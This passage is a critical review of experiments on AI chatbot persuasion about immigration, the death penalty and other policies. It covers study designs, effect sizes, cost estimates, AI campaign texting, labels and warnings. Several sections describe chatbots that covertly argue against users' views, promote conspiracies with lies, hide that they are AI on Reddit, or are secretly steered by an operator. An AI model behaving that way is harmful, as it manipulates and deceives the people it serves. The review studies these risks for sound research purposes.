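| Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 10.0 | 25 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 19 | 5 |

The article also averages tuition and the minimum wage for each direction. Working backwards from those averages gives estimates within about a point of those in the table, so the table is probably close to correct.

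All four models therefore moved far more people towards the lenient position than away from it. The experiment can't establish whether this is because they argue better for immigrants than against them, since the computer didn't randomly choose which side to argue. Supporters of in-state tuition may have had firmer views than opponents.

The yes/no measure could add to the gap. Suppose most opponents only somewhat disagreed at the start, while most supporters strongly agreed. If everyone then moved one step toward the other side on the five-point scale, many opponents would no longer count as opponents, but most supporters would go from "strongly agree" to "agree" and still count as supporters. A fairer test would give both arguments to people with the same starting view, including undecided people.

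This result also doesn't conflict with GPT-4's large lead when it argued for deportation, because that lead was over political consultants, not a control group.

### Why transcripts are hard to learn from

Researchers can search the transcripts for what made some conversations more persuasive than others. Chen and colleagues had one model compare batches of conversations and suggest explanations, then reduced these explanations to ten strategies. Another model rated each of 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on every strategy, and a research assistant checked 100 of them.

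Calls to action, such as a suggestion to contact a state representative, had the strongest association with persuasion. Each extra point on the call-to-action rating was associated with 0.379 points more movement on the five-point attitude scale. Direct rebuttals were associated with 0.334 points less movement, and sources and numbers had almost no association with movement.

A chatbot may suggest contacting a representative because the participant has just agreed with it, so an association between calls to action and persuasion does not show that a campaign should add more of them. In an invented example, 40 of 100 people come to support in-state tuition halfway through the conversation. The chatbot suggests that those 40 write to their representative and keeps rebutting the other 60. The calls to action would look extremely effective and the rebuttals harmful, even if neither had changed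 anyone's mind. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the associations correlational.

Methods that adjust for the rest of a text don't solve this problem either, because the later half of a chat depends partly on how the first half went, whereas a fixed text is complete before the participant reads it. In a proper test, researchers would decide at random, before the conversation starts, whether the chatbot may suggest an action.

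### Conversations about immigrants themselves

Some researchers use chatbots to change how people see immigrants rather than to argue for one policy. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues adapted a technique in which canvassers have long, personal conversations with people and encourage them to take another person's perspective. They assigned 1,108 American adults to an AI-led conversation about immigration or a similar one about smartphone preferences.

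The smartphone conversation is a better control than the unrelated video in the tuition experiments. Both groups chatted with an AI model, so the novelty of chatting with one can't explain a difference between them.

Immediately after the conversations, people who had discussed immigration showed less prejudice (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more support for pro-immigration policies (by 0.14 standard deviations). If the standard deviation of policy views were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the increase in support would be 3.5 points. That is well below the effect in the first tuition experiment, which was 9 percent of the range, but the tuition chatbot argued for one of the policies the survey asked about. Five weeks after the immigration conversations, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower out of 100.

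In the transcripts, the best predictor of a change in views was a sequence in which the AI asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person admitted having none, and the AI told a story about a specific immigrant. Exchanges of information alone didn't predict change. This fits the theory behind the technique, but the sequence includes the participant's reply, and people who readily admit that they lack experience may be more open to persuasion anyway.

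Jeboda and colleagues had 658 white Americans exchange five rounds of messages with GPT-4o. In one group the model presented Latine immigrants as fellow Americans, in another as both Latine and American, and in a third as a culturally separate group. The control group discussed technology in daily life. The two conversations that stressed a shared American identity made participants less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, and participants who had these conversations were more willing to help immigrants.

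The effects on actual helping behaviour and on beliefs about diversity were not statistically significant. With about 165 people per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 0.22 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily miss an effect as small as the one Costello and colleagues found. The results are encouraging for efforts to soften people's sense of "us" and "them", but they don't show a change in support for deportation or any other immigration policy.

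### Moral dilemmas and the death penalty

A chatbot might also affect views on punishment without discussing it. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave two versions of GPT-4o opposite moral outlooks: a deontological one, which judged actions by moral rules, and a utilitarian one, which judged them by their overall consequences.

Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots. In ten of them, causing harm would produce a better overall result, so rule-based and outcome-based thinking lead to different answers. In the other ten, the harm is unjustified under both. Comparing a person's answers to the two sets gives a separate score for each kind of thinking.

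In an experiment with 124 people, each chatbot moved participants towards its own outlook, and much of the change persisted two weeks later. The average rule-based score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 after conversations with the rule-based chatbot and was still 0.37 at the follow-up, so about 72 percent of the increase remained.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that answered the dilemmas alone. People in the two chatbot groups had about 56 exchanges each, far more than in any of the tuition experiments. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies from 1 to 7, including one that would let judges impose the death penalty for the most severe crimes.

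The researchers used mediation analysis, which tries to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

indirect effect = effect of the conversation on the score × difference in the policy rating that goes with one point of the score

The rule-based chatbot raised the rule-based score by 0.63 points compared with the control group. The reported indirect effect on willingness to vote for the death penalty is −0.30, so each extra point on the score must go with a willingness rating about 0.48 points lower (0.63 × −0.48 ≈ −0.30). The table gives the indirect effects with their 95 percent intervals.

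| Chatbot's outlook | Agreement with the death penalty | Intention to vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | −0.20 (−0.51 to 0.03) | −0.30 (−0.57 to −0.08) |
| Outcome-based | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.38) | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.36) |

The effect of −0.30 is 5 percent of the range from 1 to 7, and it is the only one of the four estimates distinguishable from zero. The estimate for agreement is also negative, and the data don't show that the conversation changed voting intentions without changing agreement.

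The larger problem is the second number in the multiplication, −0.48, which links scores to voting intentions. The computer randomly assigned people to chatbots, but their scores were not randomly assigned. Suppose religious participants think more in terms of rules and also oppose executions, for reasons they learned long before the study. Scores and voting intentions would then be correlated even if changing someone's score had no effect on their vote. Multiplying 0.63 by −0.48 would still give −0.30. The analysis would also show an effect of +0.30 that did not pass through the score, and the two would cancel out because nobody's view of the death penalty had changed.

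What we need to know is the total effect, which is the plain difference in death-penalty ratings between the chatbot group and the control group. Random assignment protects that comparison. Lyu and colleagues focus on the indirect effects in the main article, and these can't replace it. (The same weakness applies to the path model that Jeboda and colleagues used to link people's view of immigrants as a separate group to their willingness to help.)

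A fall in intentions to vote for introducing the death penalty might not mean that people became more lenient, even if the fall is real. The rule-based chatbot had negative indirect effects on voting intentions for all 11 policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and restrictions on guns. The researchers suggest that rule-based thinking makes people reluctant to approve any new policy that might violate a moral value. If so, the same participants might also resist a new law to abolish the death penalty. A study could test this by asking half the participants about introducing the death penalty and half about abolishing it.

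### Chatbots told to argue a side and chatbots left alone

In the tuition experiments, the chatbots were told to persuade. Most people who ask a chatbot about immigration don't expect that, and the chatbot usually hasn't been told to do it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations directly.

Their experiment covered gun control, immigration, police and taxes, with two possible proposals on each. It did not cover sentencing or the death penalty. Each of the 1,523 participants chose whether to support or oppose one proposal per topic, usually after a three-minute chat. The researchers had first surveyed 43 models on policy questions, such as whether to halve legal immigration or spend $25 billion more on border security. They used the answers to pick models that leaned conservative or liberal on each topic.

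In the steered conversations, the model had a hidden instruction to argue the conservative or liberal side. In the unsteered ones, the same models had to stay on topic but otherwise behaved as usual. A balanced chatbot presented both sides, and a control condition had no chat.

Participants ended up on the model's side in 60 percent of the steered conversations and 50 percent of the unsteered ones. The latter is about what we would expect if the chatbot had no influence and the two sides came up equally often. After adjusting for party, age and other characteristics, Aldahoul and colleagues estimated the difference at 10.6 percentage points. The unsteered models had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, and the balanced chatbot had no more effect than the control condition.

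The experiment is fairly good evidence against a sizeable effect from an ordinary chat. For unsteered chats, the researchers report an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with a 95 percent interval from 0.82 to 1.17. In the same results, an odds ratio of 1.48 corresponds to 3.5 points. By that conversion, the upper limit of 1.17 is about 1.4 points. A larger effect is unlikely, at least for these models and topics.

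A model that hasn't been instructed to take a side may also not show its lean in a short chat. It may pick the conservative answer when a survey question allows only one word, but still present both sides when someone asks it to explain a proposal. The result therefore shows that three minutes of normal use didn't noticeably move people's views towards the models' own survey answers. It doesn't show that a chatbot is harmless if it is one-sided without being instructed to be.

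The odds ratio for immigration alone was 1.45, close to the 1.48 for all four topics together. This figure combines steered and unsteered conversations, and the researchers treat it as exploratory. The odds ratio for police was 1.23 and not statistically significant. The difference between the two topics could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people are easier to persuade about immigration than about police.

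Participants changed their views less when the chatbot argued against their own party, a result the researchers had not expected and want to see replicated. The researchers measured views straight after each chat, so the experiment can't show whether the 10-point difference lasts, or whether an effect of a point or less would build up in someone who asks the same chatbot about politics every week.

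## Evidence from outside the survey and the risk of political manipulation

The fear that someone will use language models to manipulate politics depends on several premises:

1. AI-written texts and conversations change people's views.
2. Anyone can produce them cheaply and in bulk.
3. People will come across them and pay attention.
4. The changes last, and people act on them.
5. Whoever is behind the texts can stay hidden.

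Survey experiments are good evidence that texts change views, but they don't show that anyone would choose to read them, because researchers pay participants to do so. There is little dispute that the texts are cheap to produce, since the computing for one chatbot conversation about in-state tuition cost around 5 cents in early 2025. The argument that they pose a risk of political manipulation also depends on premises about attention, lasting effects, action and secrecy, which need evidence from outside the usual survey.

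### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a process with two steps. A person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and can then accept or reject it. Roughly,

average effect on the public = share of people who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

In a survey experiment, nearly everyone assigned to talk to a chatbot does so. If, outside the survey, a chatbot raises support for a policy by 5 percentage points among people who talk to it, but only one voter in 100 does, support among all voters rises by 0.05 points.

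*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates the cost of both steps. The estimate starts from the paper's first tuition experiment, in which the chatbot and the teacher's video each still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks.

People pay less attention to a video outside a survey. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduces an effect of 5 percentage points to 0.05. Campaign professionals estimated the price at about $50 per 1,000 showings, or 5 cents each, so one extra supporter would cost about $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

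To test the chatbot, the researchers bought adverts on Meta inviting people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message, or $3.63 per conversation. Computing raised this to $3.68. Assuming the chatbot would still have its full 5-point effect, they calculated a cost of $3.68 / 0.05 = $74 per person persuaded. They also tried offering people $1 to take part, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific.

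| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

This doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper, because the researchers cut the video's effect by 99 percent but didn't reduce the chatbot's. With the median expert's 14 percent, the video's effect is 0.7 points and the cost falls to $0.05 / 0.007, or about $7. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions treat the two methods differently. They also found signs in the transcripts that Prolific users were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came from Meta.

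Newer models would narrow the cost gap. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of an advertisement. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, from 5 to 7.5 points, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $32 and $49, still several times $7.

Getting enough people to talk to a chatbot is also hard. The researchers estimate that a month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them, while chatbot conversations with all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would persuade 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advert that offered payment, and 73 of them typed at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people, at a cost of roughly $4 million.

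The researchers sometimes call these people "votes", but the experiment measured support for a tuition policy. Someone can come to favour lower tuition for illegal immigrants and still vote for the same candidate.

Campaigns that use AI may also lose goodwill. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to judge a description of campaign outreach on an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the outreach was meant to inform or to persuade, and whether it came from a person or an AI chatbot. In both countries, people judged outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy when it was meant to persuade, and also when it came from AI. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it. AI had no clear effect on their stated willingness to take part, so the dislike might not stop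 people from replying. However, participants judged only a description, and people may react differently to a real message.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Someone who controls a chatbot that people already use doesn't have to recruit them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this situation with 3,160 participants over eight weeks. Random assignment gave each person one of the following:

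- a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes/no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

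The open conversation had an effect of 21 points, close to the 20 points that Chen and colleagues found for in-state tuition. These participants were therefore about as easy to persuade as people in an ordinary survey experiment, so an unusually resistant sample can't explain why the hidden persuasion had so little effect.

Fading is also unlikely to explain the gap between the effects of the open conversation and the hidden persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect shrank to 36 percent of its size, it would still be 0.13 standard deviations, nearly four times the hidden persuasion's effect.

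The estimate of 0.034 is uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size and participants' earlier answers accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their later ones, the margin of error would be about 0.05 either way. The hidden persuasion could therefore have had no effect, or an effect as large as about 0.085.

A small average effect can also mean either that hidden persuasion is weak or that it works but the policy rarely comes up. For example, if only one participant in ten raised the policy, and those people moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average over everyone would be 0.034. The average would be the same if everyone raised the policy often but the hidden arguments barely worked.

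If a chatbot's influence is limited by how often conversations give it an opening, its effect on views about immigration and punishment depends on how often people mention those subjects. Immigration might come up often for someone who needs help with a visa or is following news about deportations, while most people have little reason to bring up the death penalty. People may also hold firmer views on these subjects than on an economic policy. Because Kalla's chatbot always argued against the participant's view, we don't know what would happen if a chatbot spent eight weeks agreeing with someone who already wanted more deportations.

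Hidden steering can work in other settings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. They found that an assistant with a hidden commercial aim could change people's choices. But the participants had come for a recommendation, and few people have firm views about books they haven't read. The closest political case may be a voter who asks an assistant to explain an unfamiliar ballot measure on sentencing.

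### From views to action

Manipulation would matter more if it changed what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare and child poverty. The control group talked with an AI model about a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

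The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation 8 pence more of a bonus payment. They clicked a button to raise money for it slightly more often, but the clicking result depended on the child poverty petition.

These effects on real actions are large, but the actions didn't demand much, and the researchers paid people to take part. As with persuasion, a campaign would first have to get people into a conversation.

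The researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes predicted effects on action. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. With so few data points, the 95 percent intervals are wide (roughly −0.5 to 0.55 and −0.6 to 0.8), so a moderate link is still possible. The correlations also compare strategies, not individuals, so they don't show that people signed without being convinced.

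There is better evidence that the effects on attitudes and signing come about differently. In the first experiment, telling a model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by about the same amount as the others (12 points, compared with 13). In the second experiment, giving information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for signing. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

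A chatbot could help a campaign for or against deportation without changing anyone's stance, by getting people who already agree with it to sign a petition, donate or contact a representative. Nearly all the experiments on immigration and punishment rely on stance questions, which would not detect this effect. A campaign also couldn't use those questions to find out which of two messages would produce more signatures.

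### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Several companies sold AI texting to American campaigns in 2026. A person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). One vendor said its system can discuss police reform. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that record voters' concerns and sometimes try to change their minds.

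In the best-documented case, a political group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. Deseret News (2026) reports that those conversations took place in less than three weeks. Vector Political, another provider, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7 percent of targeted voters responded.

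| Campaign or company | Texts or recipients | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts | 1.1 million people | 10,000 | 0.9 percent |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2 percent |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | not given | not given | 1.7 percent |

These numbers measure activity, and a voter who replies hasn't necessarily changed their mind. If the conversations with the 10,000 people in Wisconsin were as effective as the tuition chatbot's, with a lasting effect of 5 points, about 500 of those people would have changed their minds. The first text could matter more than the conversations. Northeastern University (2026) describes research in which text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. The same increase among 1.1 million people would have added 2,750 voters, though some of them might have voted for Taylor's opponent.

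To measure the effect of its AI, a campaign should wait for people to reply to its texts, then randomly give them either a persuasive AI or a neutral one that only answers practical questions about voting. About 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point effect, provided they all answered a later survey. Comparing everyone the campaign texted with everyone it didn't would require far more people. If 1 percent reply and those people move by 5 points, the average effect is 0.05 points, and detecting that reliably would take more than 15 million people in each group.

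Tadepalli argues that the election results count against AI persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, and the low response rates are a much better argument. The money went on adverts made with AI rather than on conversations, nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts, and a four-point polling error could easily hide an effect of half a point.

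### Influence operations and hidden sources

Covert operations also struggle to get attention. Tadepalli describes OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models. The report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts to make the posts look popular.

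Operators have continued to use AI. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives examples from the past year, including operations that produced text quickly in many languages. The institute points out that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is. Known operations are also a biased sample, because they exclude any that nobody detected.

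Goldstein and colleagues' 2024 propaganda experiment shows what AI-written text can do when people read it, but GPT-3 wrote the articles, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. Its claim closest to immigration was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Someone could believe this factual claim and still oppose the wall, so the experiment is evidence that AI-written text can spread a false belief related to the border, but not that it changes views on immigration policy.

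Hiding that an AI wrote something is easy. Readers of AI-written messages on assault weapons nearly always thought that a person had written them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the tactics of AI accounts that debated people on Reddit without disclosing that they were AI, in a field experiment that ended early. But hiding the AI may not make it more persuasive. The tuition chatbots that posed as human were no more persuasive than those that identified themselves as AI.

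Kalla's chatbot users could know that they were talking to an AI and still not realise that it was meant to change their minds. Hiding the purpose in this way could avoid some of the dislike that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found, but it also limits what the chatbot can do, because people will notice if it keeps bringing up deportation in unrelated conversations.

### Persuasion by reasons and manipulation by deceit

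An experiment can find the same persuasive effect for an honest argument and a dishonest one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them.

Three hypothetical chatbots that argue for deportation might each raise support for it by 5 points. The first states that it is arguing for one side and gives accurate figures on the backlog in the immigration courts. The second describes a crime wave that never happened, which is clearly manipulative. The third tells only true stories, but it selects 20 murders by illegal immigrants and lets the reader conclude that such murders are common. It is also manipulative if whoever set it up meant to create a false impression, even though a fact-checker would find no false statements.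 Counting false claims will therefore miss some manipulation.

Telling the truth doesn't seem to make persuaders much more effective. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some talked to a model that argued against the theory, and others to one that argued for it and was allowed to lie. Both models changed beliefs substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth on average. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative.

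The models that argued against conspiracies produced more of the very large changes in belief than the models that promoted them. The models that argued against conspiracies also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while those that promoted conspiracies had little. False beliefs may therefore spread less easily than accurate ones from the person who first hears them. But the participants started out uncertain, so we can't assume that the same would happen with a false crime statistic among people who already want more deportations.

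False claims can also favour one political side. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that right-leaning chatbots gave more misinformation than left-leaning ones in recent election experiments. The political scientist Lisa Argyle, first author of the immigration study on generic and tailored messages, called such persuasive fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance". People have reason to object to being lied to even when the lie changes few votes.

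### How a small effect could still matter

Kalla, Simon and Tadepalli all think the difficulty of getting people's attention seriously limits AI persuasion, and the response rates support this view. But a small average effect could matter if it builds up, if a contest is close or if one organisation controls an assistant that millions of people use.

Whether effects build up depends on how quickly they fade. If each eight-week period added 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, a year of hidden persuasion would move views by about 0.22. If half of the effect faded every eight weeks, the total could never exceed

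0.034 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.068 standard deviations

Fading in the conversation experiments makes the lower figure more plausible, although people might remember an argument better if they hear it repeatedly.

Control of a popular assistant is the most serious case because it removes the cost of finding people. Suppose an assistant has 40 million American voters as users, half of whom oppose more deportations, and its operator secretly instructs it to argue for more deportations. If Kalla's 1-point effect applied here, 1 percent of the 20 million opponents, or 200,000 people, would change sides. A campaign would pay about $10 million to $15 million to persuade that many at $48 to $74 each, while the operator would pay almost nothing extra.

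That is 0.5 percent of the users, enough to decide a very close referendum on deportation. It would matter less in an ordinary election, where people vote on many issues. The estimate comes from a different policy, and the true effect could be zero. Rival campaigns can answer each other's messages, but they can't join a private conversation between a voter and an assistant. But an assistant that argued for deportation to millions of people would leave millions of transcripts, and a few suspicious users could start comparing them.

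## Labels, warnings and rules meant to limit the effect

An AI assistant that secretly argues for a policy relies on users not knowing it, so the simplest remedies tell people that a machine wrote a text or that the machine has been instructed to change their minds. Developers and governments have also set rules for how people may use AI systems and what companies must check before releasing them.

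### The same message with three different labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested authorship labels on 1,601 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each participant read one AI-written message supporting a policy on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the legal liability of social media platforms. None of the messages was about immigration or punishment. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

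Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The study had no control group, so the messages may not have caused all of this rise, but that doesn't affect the comparison between labels.

Most people believed the labels (94.6 percent of those told it was AI and 89.3 percent of those told it was a person), but the labels made no detectable difference to their views:

| Comparison | Difference in the change in support | 95 percent interval |
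|---|---|---|
| AI label minus human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label minus no label | 0.11 points | −1.73 to 1.96 |

The second row is more relevant to a labelling law, because human-written text would normally stay unlabelled. In that row, the AI label removed at most about 1.7 of the 9.74 points, or 18 percent, which rules out a large benefit from labelling.

However, 31 percent of the people who saw no label already thought that an AI had written the text, so the label raised the share who believed this by only about 64 percentage points. If the label works only by changing who people think wrote the text, the data are consistent with a reduction of up to 2.7 points (1.73 / 0.64) among people whose belief it changed.

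Older participants may be an exception, since their views moved less with the AI label than with the human one. Of the five background characteristics the researchers examined, only age gave a clear result, and it barely reached statistical significance.

### Why the policies were unfamiliar

In an earlier version of the article, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) explain that they drew the policies from a set of less polarized issues, on which people probably had weak views and would be open to persuasion. A label can reduce a message's effect only if the message has one, so this choice gave the labels the best chance of making a visible difference.

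The result is also hard to apply to deportation or the death penalty, because people with no strong view on geoengineering have little reason to look for an excuse to dismiss a message about it. Someone who has opposed deportation for years has more reason to dismiss a message supporting it, and an AI label might provide the excuse. The label could also make a message more persuasive, if readers see an AI as less partisan than a politician. The experiment with presidential speeches suggested that the effect of a source can depend heavily on what people expect it to say.

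Testing labels on an entrenched issue would take many more people. Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 500 people per label to detect a difference of 3 points. If a message on deportation moved people by only 3 points and a label removed a third of that, the difference would be 1 point, and detecting it would take nine times as many people, or about 4,500 per label.

### Opposing arguments credited to AI

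In *Receptive to AI* (2025), Louise Lu and Zakary Tormala of Stanford University and Adam Duhachek of the University of Illinois Chicago describe four experiments, with about 2,100 people, in which the source did matter. Participants read a message that argued against their own view, and the researchers varied only who was said to have written it. According to Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, the researchers prepared the messages themselves, so these experiments test the effect of believing that an AI wrote a message, regardless of who actually did.

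In the first two experiments, on universal healthcare, people thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than another participant or an expert. In the third, people were more open to a message about vaccination, and more willing to share it and look for more information, when it came from an AI model than when it came from a social media influencer. In the fourth, on gun control, people who thought the message came from an AI also felt warmer towards the other side than those who thought it came from an advocacy group (40.5 against 36.0 on the researchers' scale).

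| | Gallegos and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Four less familiar policies | Healthcare, vaccination, gun control |
| Direction of the message | For the policy, whatever the reader thought | Against the reader's view |
| Alternative to the AI label | Policy expert, or no label | Participant, expert, influencer or advocacy group |
| Main outcome | Stance | Ratings of the source, openness, feelings about opponents |

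The two sets of results mostly don't conflict, because people can be open to an argument without changing their stance. Lu and colleagues mention preliminary evidence of attitude change, but their main results concern openness.

The AI label made people more willing to share a message in the Stanford experiments but not in the one by Gallegos and colleagues. The choice of human source could explain this difference. Many people distrust influencers and advocacy groups, so an AI may only have looked good by comparison. Without an unlabelled message, we can't tell whether crediting the AI made people more open or crediting the influencer made them less so.

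Studies of conversations are also inconclusive. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37 percent higher odds of moving towards that opponent's view, but they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. The tuition chatbots were equally persuasive whether they claimed to be human or AI.

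If the Stanford results hold for immigration, a label might make people more willing to consider the other side's case, even if that case is misleading. Tormala points out that the experiments didn't depend on whether the information was accurate.

### A warning about motives

A label identifies the author but not the author's aim, which may matter because the Stanford participants assumed that an AI had less wish to persuade them than a person did. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that corrects this assumption. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

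The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, people discussed one of 15 questions with Grok 4.5. The questions included:

- whether illegal immigration increases crime
- whether people convicted of murder should receive the death penalty
- whether immigrants brought to the country illegally as children should be allowed to stay and work, if they have lived there for at least ten years and finished high school there

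The chatbot argued against the participant's starting view, or for a random side if that view was near the middle.

Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's answers by 48.1 percent (95 percent interval 36.8 to 59.5). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference.

The figure of one half is less certain than its interval suggests. When the researchers combined the results in points, the warning reduced the shift in people's views by 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.42 points among people who saw no warning. The two calculations weight the individual results differently, and the average of 8.42 is itself very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34).

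The true percentage could also be higher than 48, because extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion. Suppose unwarned people move 8 points, 2 of them from this drift, and the warning reduces the movement by 3.8 points. It has then removed 48 percent of the total change but 63 percent of the persuasion.

The percentage combines 32 estimates, two from the housing experiment and 30 from the second experiment (15 questions with two versions of the warning). The estimates varied no more than chance would explain, but this doesn't show that the warning works equally well on every subject, because the second experiment had only about 27 people per question in each group. If changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate for the death penalty alone would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

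Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect). This is a greater worry here than in most persuasion studies, because the warning is itself a hint to resist and the difference is only about two points. The housing score included a choice of which charity should get $100, which makes a demand effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Orchinik and Rand measured views only right after the conversation, so we don't know whether people would remember the warning a week later. We also don't know whether the warning makes people resist accurate arguments. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could easily be chance, but someone can trust AI in general and still discount a correct crime statistic from a chatbot. A better test would randomly give people accurate or misleading arguments about immigrant crime, with or without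 the warning. A useful warning would weaken the misleading arguments more than the accurate ones.

This result is much better than the one for slanted writing suggestions, where warnings didn't help. This may be because people in a conversation can see the arguments as someone else's, while people using autocomplete put them into their own essays.

### How developers test for persuasion

When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024, it compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall but did better in three of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated the model's text as just inside "medium" risk. Under its rules at the time, a "high" rating would have delayed release until safeguards reduced the risk. Recent models that beat expert debaters would presumably score higher on such a test.

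In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI removed persuasion from its main system for tracking severe risks. It now relies instead on its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that the persuasive power of AI in politics was still contested.

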